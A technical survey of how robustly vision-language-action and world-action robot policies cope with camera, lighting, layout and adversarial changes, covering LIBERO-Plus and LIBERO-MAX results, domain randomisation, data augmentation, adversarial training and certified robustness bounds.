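A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on a vast number of ordinary images and texts, so it might recognise a cup in red light even if none of the robot's demonstrations used it. In simulation, recent models cope well with changed lighting and backgrounds but do much worse when a camera has moved. A few small tests on real robots suggest that the simulated lighting changes may have been too easy.

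### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the banana" and, usually, the robot's joint positions. It outputs actions in chunks. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually build one. They take a vision-language model with billions of parameters, which can already relate pictures to words, and train it on large collections of robot recordings. Then they fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of the task, recorded with the robot, objects and scene it will be used with.

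The training is a form of behaviour cloning. Some models, including the original OpenVLA, divide each movement into a limited number of values and choose among them, much as a language model chooses words. Others, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, start with random numbers and gradually turn them into a chunk. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

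$$A_\tau = (1-\tau)\,A + \tau\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and a network $U$ learns to predict the direction $\epsilon - A$ from the mixture, the images and the instruction. In use, the software begins with pure noise $a$ at $\tau = 1$ and works back to $\tau = 0$ in steps of size $\Delta\tau$:

$$a \;\leftarrow\; a - \Delta\tau \; U(a, \tau, \text{images}, \text{instruction}).$$

If the predicted directions are right, the result is a chunk that a demonstrator might have produced. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) takes four such steps, and the images influence all of them.

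Robot recordings are scarce and often show similar scenes, so developers hope the earlier training on images and text will fill the gaps. *World Pilot* (2026) credits this training and training on video for its good results when the lighting or background changes or the images are noisy.

### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, in four groups of ten. The standard test closely resembles the demonstrations. Strong models now succeed in more than 98% of runs, so the test can hardly distinguish between them.

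In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 10,030 variants of these tasks with seven kinds of change. They moved the overview camera by up to 75° around the scene, placed it up to twice as far away, or turned it by 2° to 10°. They also changed the arm's starting joint angles, shifted the target object or added unfamiliar objects, varied the light, and replaced the textures of the room and table. Finally, they degraded the images with blur and similar effects, and had a language model rewrite the instructions.

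The table shows the percentage of successful runs. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different method, and π0.5 is the successor to π0. The figures for π0.5 come from *ΔWAM*, which presents its own *world-action model*, a type of model that also learns to predict how the scene will look after the robot has moved.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0.5 | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
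| None (original tasks) | 97.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera position or direction | 56.4 | 10.4 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9 | 38.7 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 69.9 | 85.7 | 58.4 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 49.9 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Light | 88.7 | 76.8 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Background textures | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 70.5 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
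| All changes, as reported | 69.6 | 55.8 | 85.7 | 87.8 |

The original OpenVLA scored 15.6% overall and 8.1% under changed lighting. OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 76.8% under changed lighting. Both models used a single overview camera and started from the same pretrained network, so broad pretraining alone doesn't make a model robust to lighting, and the fine-tuning method also matters a great deal.

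Fei and colleagues also applied two changes at once to OpenVLA-OFT. If changes act independently, each should reduce success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. With the table's figures, changed light and a moved camera together would then leave a success rate of

$$97.1\% \times \frac{88.7}{97.1} \times \frac{56.4}{97.1} \approx 52\%.$$

In their experiment, pairs of changes consistently reduced performance more than would be expected if the effects of each change were independent. Good scores on single changes therefore tend to overestimate how well a robot would do in a kitchen where somebody has moved both the lamp and the camera.

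### Why does a moved camera do more harm than changed light?

Changed light alters the colours in an image but leaves the cup in the same part of it, and the right movement stays the same. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, call a visual change *task-preserving* if the expert's action $a^*$ is the same for the clean observation $s^c$ and the changed one $s^n$:

$$a^*(s^c) = a^*(s^n).$$

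A moved camera is also task-preserving by this definition, but it shifts the cup's apparent position, like the slipped camera described earlier. Turning the camera by 2° to 10° shifts the apparent position of a cup 1 m away by 3 to 18 cm. If the cup or the arm starts somewhere else, the policy has to work out a new movement.

Pretraining on photographs and captions probably helps less with this. A caption may identify a cup in a picture, but it rarely includes the cup's distance from a gripper.

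Fei and colleagues found evidence that many models rely on object positions learned from the demonstrations. When they split the layout changes into two types, adding objects reduced several models' success only slightly, but moving the target object reduced it substantially. The models had apparently learned to ignore clutter but still depended on the target being roughly where it had been in the demonstrations.

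A camera on the robot's wrist can compensate for a moved overview camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the overview camera, so the wrist view still shows where the object is relative to the gripper. Without the wrist view, OpenVLA-OFT's score under camera changes fell from 56.4% to 10.4%. The wrist view also helps explain the good results under changed light. Several models still completed 43% to 67% of tasks when Fei and colleagues replaced the overview image with black, but almost none when both images were black. A fault in the wrist camera could therefore be much more serious than the table suggests.

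The contrast between geometry and appearance depends partly on how large researchers make each change. Moving a camera by 75° is a large change, and there is no common scale for comparing it with a brighter lamp. Appearance changes can also cause many failures. D'urso and colleagues tested much smaller policies, without this kind of pretraining, in simulation. In one task, a policy trained on 50 demonstrations passed a cube from one arm to the other in 96% of runs. Its average success fell to 30% across 22 conditions with different surfaces, lighting, shadows and distracting objects. The large models' scores of around 90% for light and background suggest that they have an advantage here, although the tasks and amounts of training data differ too much for a direct comparison.

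### Instructions that make no difference

Most models also scored fairly well when the instructions were worded differently, but tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that this was because the models largely ignored the instructions. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT empty instructions, its success in LIBERO's object tasks hardly changed, and it fell significantly only in the long tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in an otherwise identical scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

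A model that ignores its instructions will still score well when somebody rewords them, just as some driving models kept their scores when their images were black. *World Pilot* therefore treats the language score as a sanity check rather than a measure of robustness.

Tsagkas and colleagues observed a related failure on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on two tasks, turning a carrot by 90° and moving a banana back by 5 cm. It performed both almost perfectly but could not reliably turn the banana when asked. The demonstrations had always paired each movement with the same object, and the model had apparently learned to link the two. The researchers were testing a rival model of their own, which did transfer the movement, but their result still shows that a model can learn to recognise an object and perform a movement without being able to combine them reliably.

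### How far have the scores risen?

The rise from 69.6% to 87.8% in about a year may be overstated, because the second figure doesn't match the scores for the individual changes. LIBERO-Plus has more variants of some kinds than of others, and *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of each. Weighting the seven scores from *ΔWAM* by these numbers gives an overall success rate of about 82.8%, which is below that of π0.5. The same calculation reproduces the totals for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT to within 0.1 points, so at least one of the figures in *ΔWAM* is probably wrong.

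Ma and colleagues ran their own test on a different model, ABot-M0, which they had trained only on the standard LIBERO data. It succeeded on 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks. It did worst with changed starting poses (60.77%) and camera views (65.67%) and best with changed light (94.92%) and backgrounds (94.05%). OpenVLA-OFT's results showed the same pattern.

The weakness under camera changes also appears on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark with two-armed robots and the same seven kinds of change. *ΔWAM* reports results for six models on this benchmark. No model exceeded 45.6% when the camera changed, and the model from *ΔWAM* reached only 19.1%. However, that model handled new object layouts much better on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, where it scored 91.3%, than on LIBERO-Plus, where it scored 58.4%.

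Training a model on more camera views can help it cope with camera changes. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied runs, and its success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The weakness therefore came largely from gaps in the training data rather than a limit on what the network could learn. But success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

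Such training makes it hard to compare models. The same procedure generated the additional data and the test, so the 92.8% measures how well the model handles changes that its developers anticipated. *ΔWAM*, in contrast, fine-tuned its model only on the official LIBERO demonstrations. It also lists two results for the same model, π0, that are similar on the original tasks (94.2% and 91.3%) but differ widely under camera changes (13.8% and 61.0%). A gap of ten points between two models in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

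Using a larger network doesn't reliably help. Ma and colleagues trained versions of ABot-M0 with language models of different sizes and tested them on 50 two-armed tasks in randomised scenes. The success rate was 80.5% with 0.8 billion parameters, 83.9% with 2 billion, 85.1% with 4 billion and 83.7% with 9 billion. The results show no steady improvement with size, although the small drop at 9 billion may be due to chance because they trained each version only once.

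### When the change comes during the task

In LIBERO-Plus, the scene is already different when the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if something changes after the robot has begun to act. They ran each task twice with the same starting state and random seed. The first run had no change. In the second, the software repeated the first run's actions until the gripper first came close to a particular object, then introduced a change that lasted until the end. Any difference in the outcome was therefore due to the change.

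They did this for 8,000 pairs of runs and 14 policies, both vision-language-action and world-action models. Every policy's success rate fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Many of the initial scenes already came from harder versions of LIBERO, so even the best policies succeeded in only about 80% of runs without the additional change. The table shows how the losses varied with the type of event.

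| Event during the task | Median loss among 14 policies (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The target object or its destination moves | 34 | 21–52 |
| The camera moves or image noise begins | 25 | 13–50 |
| The light or textures change, or extra objects appear | 5 | 1–16 |
| An obstacle appears near the path | 4 | 2–8 |

The small loss from obstacles may be misleading. Success meant completing the task, so a robot that hit the obstacle but still finished would presumably count as successful.

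Some results were far from the medians. The success rate of one world-action model, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when image noise began. Another, HiMem-WAM, was unusually resistant to camera changes. World-action models were not consistently better or worse than the other type.

A model's average success rate can also fall only slightly because it was low to begin with. SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points, but it had initially succeeded in only 26.1% of runs, and the events made it fail in 56.1% of those. MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after the events (66.9%), still failed in 20.8% of the runs it would otherwise have completed.

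One might expect a change in the middle of a task to be worse than one at the start. For camera changes, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in three policies:

| Policy | Original view | Changed from the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

A robot that starts with the familiar view can do part of the task before the view changes. The size of the change only partly explains X-VLA's poor results. When the camera was shifted from the start of the run by a quarter of the original amount, X-VLA still succeeded in only 36.0% of runs.

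In some cases, however, the timing of the change was harmful. The three policies failed 84 runs in total when the view changed during the task, even though they completed the same tasks with either the original or the changed view throughout. The robots may have reached positions from which the new view was harder to use.

Another possible cause is that a robot finishes its current chunk of actions before it looks again. After an event, π0.5 typically carried out two more actions based on the old scene, and Fast-WAM seven. But 13 of the 84 failed runs included no such actions. Looking more often did not solve the problem either, as all four policies compared did worse with an event than without one at every interval tested. X-VLA's success rate after an event was 10.8% when it used new images every two actions and 39.2% when it did so every 16. This fits the earlier finding that frequent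 reactions can amplify a policy's errors, although some other policies did best at intermediate intervals.

### Tests on real robots

The physical tests described here used π0 and π0.5, whose developers have released the weights. Closed commercial models such as Google's Gemini Robotics may behave differently.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes deliberate attacks on a surgical robot in a laboratory. The robot either removed pieces of foam, which stood in for dead tissue, from a soft artificial wound or pushed a needle into artificial tissue. The study compared π0 with two smaller policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, which have no language model. The attacker altered the video on its way to the policy, either to disrupt the robot's movement as much as possible or to push it in a chosen direction. Some alterations were too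 faint to notice easily, while others resembled changes in brightness or contrast.

Across 620 trials, the attacks reduced success by an average of 61 percentage points. Averaged over both tasks and all attacks, success rates fell from 60% to 5% for π0, from 75% to 15% for ACT, and from 80% to 13% for Diffusion Policy. With ten trials per condition, the differences between the policies are uncertain, but π0's broad pretraining clearly did not protect it. Random noise had little effect on any policy, so the particular pattern of the alterations caused the failures.

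The study assumes a *white-box* attacker, who knows the policy's weights and, for some attacks, its training data and current camera image. This is a strong assumption, though less so for models with public weights. Two tests in which the attacker knew less gave mixed results. A fixed pattern designed for ACT did little harm to π0. Brightness-like alterations designed for ACT did disrupt π0, but those designed for one surgical task had only a limited effect on the other. An attacker would also need access to the video connection. If an attack did succeed, a human supervisor might not react quickly enough. In an informal test, nine students took between 1.8 and 6.3 seconds on average, depending on the attack, to notice that something was wrong, and by then the gripper was 12 to 43 mm off course.

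These alterations came from an optimisation, so they don't show the effect of ordinary changes in lighting. *ΔWAM* measured that effect in a small physical test. A robot controlled by π0.5 moved cooking ingredients and was scored on its progress from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.73 in normal light, 0.53 in red light, 0.10 in green light and 0.10 with a different background on the table. On LIBERO-Plus, the same type of model had scored 96.9% with changed light and 94.6% with changed backgrounds.

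This contradicts the rule that only geometry causes serious trouble. In another task, inserting test tubes, coloured light and new object layouts each reduced π0.5's score from 0.83 to 0.50. But green light is an unusually strong change, the team was comparing π0.5 with its own model, and it ran only three trials per condition. A robot that succeeds 40% of the time has about a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all three. *World Pilot* gives much more informative results because it used 20 trials per setting. If a robot succeeds in all 20, its true success rate is probably above 86%.

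Researchers can run thousands of trials in simulation, but only with the changes they have programmed. LIBERO-Plus varies the colour and direction of the light, the highlights and the shadows, but a real camera may also adjust its exposure or lose detail in glare. The model in *ΔWAM* takes 0.43 seconds to make a prediction. This delay has no effect if the simulated world stands still in the meantime, but a real object may roll away. A failed run in simulation can be reset, whereas some failures in the surgical experiments snapped the needle.

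## Does training for robustness work?

Further training on varied camera views made OpenVLA-OFT much better at coping with a moved camera, but the same procedure generated the training and test views. It is harder to establish whether such training also prepares a robot for kinds of change that were absent from the training data.

### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* varies the physics, noise and appearance of a simulation during training. Let $\xi$ be one choice of settings, such as the robot's mass and the floor's friction, and let $P$ be the distribution from which the engineers draw it. If a policy with weights $\theta$ earns the reward $J_\theta(\xi)$ under those settings, training looks for

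$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[J_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) randomised properties of a humanoid robot, its surroundings, its joints and their controller at the start of each run, and pushed the robot every five seconds.

The method assumes that reality resembles something in $P$ and that the average is a good measure of success. Suppose policy A lands a drone in 99% of flights in light wind but only 40% in strong gusts, while policy B lands it in 95% of flights in both conditions. If 5% of the simulated flights have strong gusts, A has the better average (96%), so training favours A. If 10% do, A's average drops to 93% and training favours B. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) criticises domain randomisation for sacrificing accuracy for a good average, and adds that no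 simulator covers the full range of real robots and surroundings.

*GzDRL* (2026) measured a small version of this trade-off. The researchers trained a simulated quadrotor to balance a pendulum, varying the quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10%. The resulting policy scored lower during training than one trained with fixed physics (398 compared with 428), but higher in 1,000 tests with varied physics (643 compared with 440). The tests favoured this policy because it had also been trained with varied physics.

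Physical robots provide a harder test. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation stayed upright in 95% of runs in one simulated test, about as often as two policies trained with it (91% and 94%). However, that policy was also tested without randomisation. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and the robot fell immediately.

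The choice of what to vary also matters. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained vision-language-action models in simulation and tested them on a real robot without further training. Varying the camera's position and the table's height helped most. Changing the light from frame to frame typically added only 0% to 2%.

### Altered images and missing cameras

*Data augmentation* alters recorded images but keeps the recorded action as the correct answer. It needs no simulator, but it assumes that the expert would act the same way after seeing the altered image. *Sensor dropout* randomly withholds one sensor's data during training so that the policy cannot depend entirely on that sensor.

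In *LA-JEPA*, Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both methods on a small world-action model. They left 30% of the training samples unaltered. In the others, they randomly changed brightness and colour, added blur or fog, or rotated the overview image as if the camera had turned by up to 4°. They also sometimes withheld a camera's images or the robot's readings of its own joints (*proprioception*). They then removed one component at a time, keeping the demonstrations, training length and random seed the same. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

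| Removed from training | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, clean scenes | RoboTwin, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 33.1 |
| Image augmentation | 95.6 | 66.5 | 83.2 | 18.0 |
| Camera dropout | 97.8 | 75.5 | 85.0 | 35.9 |
| Proprioception dropout | 98.4 | 78.6 | 84.8 | 31.9 |

Image augmentation contributed by far the most, and it also helped slightly on the unchanged tasks. Camera dropout helped on LIBERO-Plus. It appeared to hurt in randomised RoboTwin scenes, but that may be due to chance.

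In separate training runs, image augmentation raised success from 43.9% to 72.5% with moved cameras and from 73.3% to 83.6% with image noise. Both policies in this comparison adapted their image encoders, and only one trained on augmented images. The lowest score with moved cameras was 11.4%, but comparing it with the 72.5% from the full set of methods is less fair because the low-scoring policy differed in several ways. Training withheld only its wrist camera, its image encoder was frozen, and it trained for fewer steps.

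Withholding either camera, rather than only the wrist camera, raised success with moved cameras from 11.4% to 43.8%. The policy may have learned to interpret the new view, or it may have learned to rely on the wrist camera, which LIBERO-Plus does not move.

Clémente and colleagues also found a fault in LIBERO-Plus. In 8,493 of its 10,030 variants, the released software appends a description of the change, such as "light 1", to the robot's instruction. When they corrected the instructions, Fast-WAM's score rose from 51.5% to 70.8%, while π0.5's rose by only 1.4 points. Published differences between models therefore partly reflect how much the stray text affects each model's score. The comparison in the table is still fair because all the policies received the same faulty instructions.

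The policy that Clémente and colleagues tested on a real robot had trained without image augmentation, so their evidence for augmentation comes only from simulation.

### When augmentation removes useful information

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, showed how augmentation can go wrong when it alters something the task depends on. They shone a spotlight on the workspace of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, and searched for the most harmful colour, brightness and position. In simulation, the spotlight reduced success on all three groups of tasks to zero, from 58% to 89% in normal light. Training with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness seemed to solve the problem, since the model then did about as well under the spotlight as in normal light.

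The real robot then had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. With augmentation, it succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials in normal light, compared with 78.8% without. In another test, a model trained with augmentation still succeeded in up to 90.5% of trials when the researchers removed all colour from its images. A large change of hue can turn a red ball blue while leaving the word "red" in the instruction, so the training had taught the model to ignore colour.

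To fix this, the researchers left hue unchanged and varied the other properties. The robot then succeeded at the ball task 95.0% of the time in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. Watanabe and colleagues call this adversarial training, but in practice it is data augmentation with a better choice of changes. They drew the changes at random because searching for the worst one would have taken too much computation.

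### Training against the worst case

*Adversarial training* replaces the average over alterations with the worst alteration within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each training example, the inner maximization finds the most harmful change $\delta_i$, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to withstand it. The method assumes that $y_i$ remains the right answer for every permitted change. Software usually approximates the inner maximum with a gradient method such as FGSM.

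*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) studied the drawbacks of adversarial training for a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about 1 m. One network detected gestures in camera images that switch the robot on or off. Another turned 541 lidar distances into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "left forward".

They trained the gesture network with FGSM and a limit of 0, 1 or 2 brightness levels per pixel. For the lidar network they used a more general method with *safety domains*, sets of inputs $D_j$ that all require a particular kind of answer $z_j$:

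$$\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_j}L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),z_j\big)\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of safety relative to ordinary accuracy, and $z_j$ is any command that does not move the robot forward. At safety level 1, the domains contain scans with three neighbouring distances below 20 cm. At level 2, one such distance is enough, and level 3 also allows the remaining distances to be longer. The training used an upper bound on the loss across each domain, so the finished networks provably do not drive forward for any scan in the domains.

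### Three kinds of error and a theorem

Lechner and colleagues defined three kinds of error, using a threshold $\eta$ for an unacceptable loss:

- A *transient error* is an isolated input whose loss is above $\eta$, although the loss is below $\eta$ for all other inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$. An example would be one misread gesture among many similar ones.
- A *systematic error* means that the loss is above $\eta$ for every input, as with a robot that always steers too far left.
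- A *conditional error* is a set of inputs on which the average loss is above $\eta$, while the average over all other inputs is below it. A robot that fails only near obstacles has such an error.

Let $D$ be all the safety domains together, and suppose that training has reduced the worst loss in them to at most $\delta$. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x\in D\big]\ \le\ \delta\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x\notin D\big].$$

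The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The second requires the loss on new data to be at least as large as the loss on training data, and the training loss to be at least $\delta$, which excludes tasks that the network can fit almost perfectly. The domains must also be bounded and must not contradict the training labels. If distant examples also don't affect each other and retraining doesn't create errors by itself, any errors that the safety training adds must lie near the edges of the domains.

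The theorem compares two groups of inputs for the same network. It does not prove that safety training causes more errors outside the domains than ordinary training does, so that claim depends on the experiment.

### Why did the provably safe networks drive worse?

The robot attempted seven routes with each lidar network.

| Training of the lidar network | Accuracy on validation data | Routes completed |
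|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only when the robot was driving forwards, such as around boxes and along a narrow hallway. In such places, a scan that permits forward movement can closely resemble one that forbids it. A network that must always stop for the second scan may also stop for the first. This fits the prediction that errors gather near the edges of the domains. The level 3 network had a more basic problem, as it gave the correct output for only 57.3% of its training examples.

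The gesture network wrongly switched the robot on or off twice when trained ordinarily, twice when trained with a limit of one brightness level, and 18 times when trained with a limit of two. The mistakes were spread across the seven test scenarios, as expected of transient errors.

None of the routes included an attack, so the experiment measured how much the protection impaired normal navigation but not how much it helped under attack. The ordinary lidar network completed all seven routes, yet a suitable pattern of lidar readings could make it command "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. If the robot works near people, avoiding one collision may be worth several abandoned routes. Seven routes are also too few to measure the impairment precisely.

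### Do larger networks remove the cost?

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models to find out whether bigger networks and newer training methods help. In one task, networks trained on summer and winter images steered a simulated car in summer, winter, autumn and at night, with 100 runs in each condition. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs. No network trained adversarially with large values of $\varepsilon$ drove safely, even in those two seasons.

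Adversarial training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. It prepared the networks only for changes of at most eight brightness levels per pixel. Autumn leaves and darkness change images by more than that, so the networks lost accuracy while gaining protection against a different kind of change.

The gesture task produced a more hopeful result. Lechner and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with harmful changes to both its weights and its images. It classified 88.9% of new images correctly, and 89.7% of the validation images under attack. The same network with ordinary training scored 85.9% and 20.8%, so robustness training apparently did not reduce its accuracy on new images. The best ordinarily trained network of any size scored 94.1% on new images but only 0.8% under attack. Whether robustness training lowers accuracy on new images therefore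 depends on which network is used as the baseline. This comparison did not involve a moving robot.

Adversarial training helped the walking robot ANYmal, with almost no loss of accuracy in following commands. The attacks imitated errors and forces that a walking robot encounters, which may be why this training was more useful than training against faint pixel noise.

### Can a robot borrow protection from another task?

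Adversarial training is expensive to repeat for every task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, therefore tried to reuse it. They subtracted the weights of a policy's image encoder before adversarial training, $\theta_i$, from the weights afterwards, $\theta_i^R$. They averaged the resulting updates from several source tasks and added the average to the encoder of a policy for a different task:

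$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^R-\theta_i,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{target}}+r\,\frac{\bar\Delta}{\|\bar\Delta\|}.$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average update and $r$ is the average length of the individual updates. Rescaling helps because updates from different tasks point in different directions and partly cancel. In simulation, averaging two updates reduced their length from 10.6 to 7.8.

The physical test ran π0 on a robot arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks in each condition. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with a printed adversarial patch. Updates borrowed from two other tasks raised success with the patch to 45.8%, recovering just over half of the loss. An update from a single other task raised it to only 27.5%.

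Adversarial training on the target task itself reached 48.5%. This comparison makes the borrowed update seem to need less training than it does, because it leaves out the adversarial training already done on the other tasks. The physical test also lacked a random patch, so obstruction alone may explain part of the original drop. Zhang and colleagues did not report how well the protected policies worked on the real robot without a patch. In simulation, the borrowed update usually reduced success without an attack by only a few percentage points.

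The protection was weaker when the researchers optimised new patches against the protected OpenVLA-OFT. The model's success rate fell from 95.4% to 81.2% on one group of simulated tasks and from 79.4% to 46.6% on another. Training on the target tasks themselves left a similar weakness.

The protection almost completely failed against a different type of patch attack. With updates borrowed from training against the first type, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 59.2% of runs on one group of tasks under that type, but in only 2.0% under the second. With updates from a broader defence, it succeeded in 72.4% and 71.8% respectively. The method transferred protection between tasks, but did not extend it to attacks absent from the source training.

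### Penalising different actions for the same state

A policy can also be *regularised*, which here means adding a penalty if it responds differently to observations that require the same action. The penalty on abrupt changes in action that helped the simulated Ant robot follows this principle. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, applied it to images of one scene from two cameras. If the policy chooses actions $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the two images and the expert's action is $a^*$, the loss is

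$$\tfrac12\big(\|a_0-a^*\|^2+\|a_1-a^*\|^2\big)+\lambda\|a_0-a_1\|^2=\|\bar a-a^*\|^2+(1+4\lambda)\,\|d\|^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the two actions and $d$ is half their difference. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary augmentation. With $\lambda=2$, the value Huang and colleagues used, disagreement between the two views counts nine times as much.

The penalty is suitable only if both observations require the same action. It would do harm if applied to two lidar scans that look alike but lie on either side of a stopping distance. It would also harm a world-action model's predictions of future images, which should differ between cameras. With $\lambda=2$, the penalty would shrink the predicted difference to a ninth of its true size and blur the two views together, so the researchers left the predicted images out of it.

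Their comparison had a good baseline, a model trained on the same pairs of images with $\lambda=0$. Both models used only the overview camera, so neither could rely on a steady wrist view. When the camera moved around the scene to positions beyond the range used in training, the penalty raised success by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 17.0), and by 15.5 points in a second training run. It did not raise success at new positions within that range.

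### Does wide enough variation cover the unexpected?

Somebody chooses the variations in each of these methods: the simulator settings, the image changes, the limit $\varepsilon$ or the pairs of views. An early version of Huang and colleagues' training data had no views from more than 31° to the side, and every variant of their method failed on the most extreme views. The smallest model from Clémente and colleagues succeeded in 95.5% of LIBERO-Plus runs with changed lighting but only 58.3% with changed starting poses, which image augmentation cannot create.

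The argument for wide variation is that a policy that has to work in thousands of different simulated worlds can't rely on shortcuts specific to any one of them, so the real world may be just another variation. The bicycle robot supports this, since no simulator reproduced the real machine exactly, and the gains with camera positions beyond the training range support it too. In Watanabe and colleagues' experiment, training that never varied hue still helped the robot under coloured light.

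RoboTwin allows a rough comparison of the two positions. Its randomised scenes add clutter, unfamiliar objects and new textures. The image augmentation of Clémente and colleagues included none of these, but this general variation still raised success in those scenes from 18.0% to 33.1%. Adding demonstrations from randomised scenes to the training data raised success to 89.4% for a model of the same size. The larger training set had about ten times as many demonstrations, which may explain part of the increase, but training on the relevant kind of variation probably explains much of it.

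Training on wide variation seems to generalise best to larger changes of a kind already in the training data, and sometimes to related kinds. The autumn drives and the second type of patch suggest that it can fail completely on a different kind of change. Tests that hold back an entire kind of change, rather than just its most extreme values, would measure this more directly.

Some unexpected inputs also require a new action. Blurring or recolouring images of dry roads may help a car recognise a road in poor light, but the action recorded with those images is still to drive on. To learn to stop at a flood, the car needs training examples in which stopping is correct, or a reward for stopping, so someone has to anticipate floods.

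## What can be proved, and what can testing show?

Varied training may make failures rarer, but engineers still need to know which failures remain. They can try to prove that a robot is safe for every input in a defined set, or they can test it on a sample of inputs. A proof does not cover inputs outside that set, and a sample can miss rare ones.

### Passing a range through a network

Suppose one unit of a network computes $y = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ and each input may be wrong by up to 0.1. The first term can then be wrong by 0.2 and the second by 0.3, so $y$ can be wrong by at most 0.5. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, if the inputs lie within $r$ of their central values $c$, the outputs lie within $r'$ of $c'$, where

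$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, and doing the same to both ends of each range gives the range for the next layer. At the last layer, the result is a range that contains every possible output.

These *interval bounds* are often too wide because they are calculated as if each unit varied independently, even when units share inputs. If two units both output $x$ and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But if $x$ can vary by 0.1 either way, the interval method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Many verification programs therefore bound each unit between two linear functions of the inputs, which takes more computation but lets shared terms cancel.

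### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such bounds to choose a robot's actions. Their method, CARRL, starts with a trained network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the expected sum of later rewards. The robot observes $\hat s$ and assumes that the true state is within $\varepsilon$ of it. It then looks for

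$$\arg\max_a\ \min_{\|s-\hat s\|\le\varepsilon} Q(s,a).$$

An action's exact minimum value across the possible true states usually takes too long to compute, so CARRL uses a guaranteed lower bound. Suppose action A is worth 8 at the observed state but anything from 4 to 10 at the possible true states, while B is worth 6.5 at the observed state and between 6 and 7 at the others. An ordinary policy picks A, while CARRL picks B because its lower bound is higher. Since no action can be worth more than 10 and B is worth at least 6, B is worth at most 4 less than the best action.

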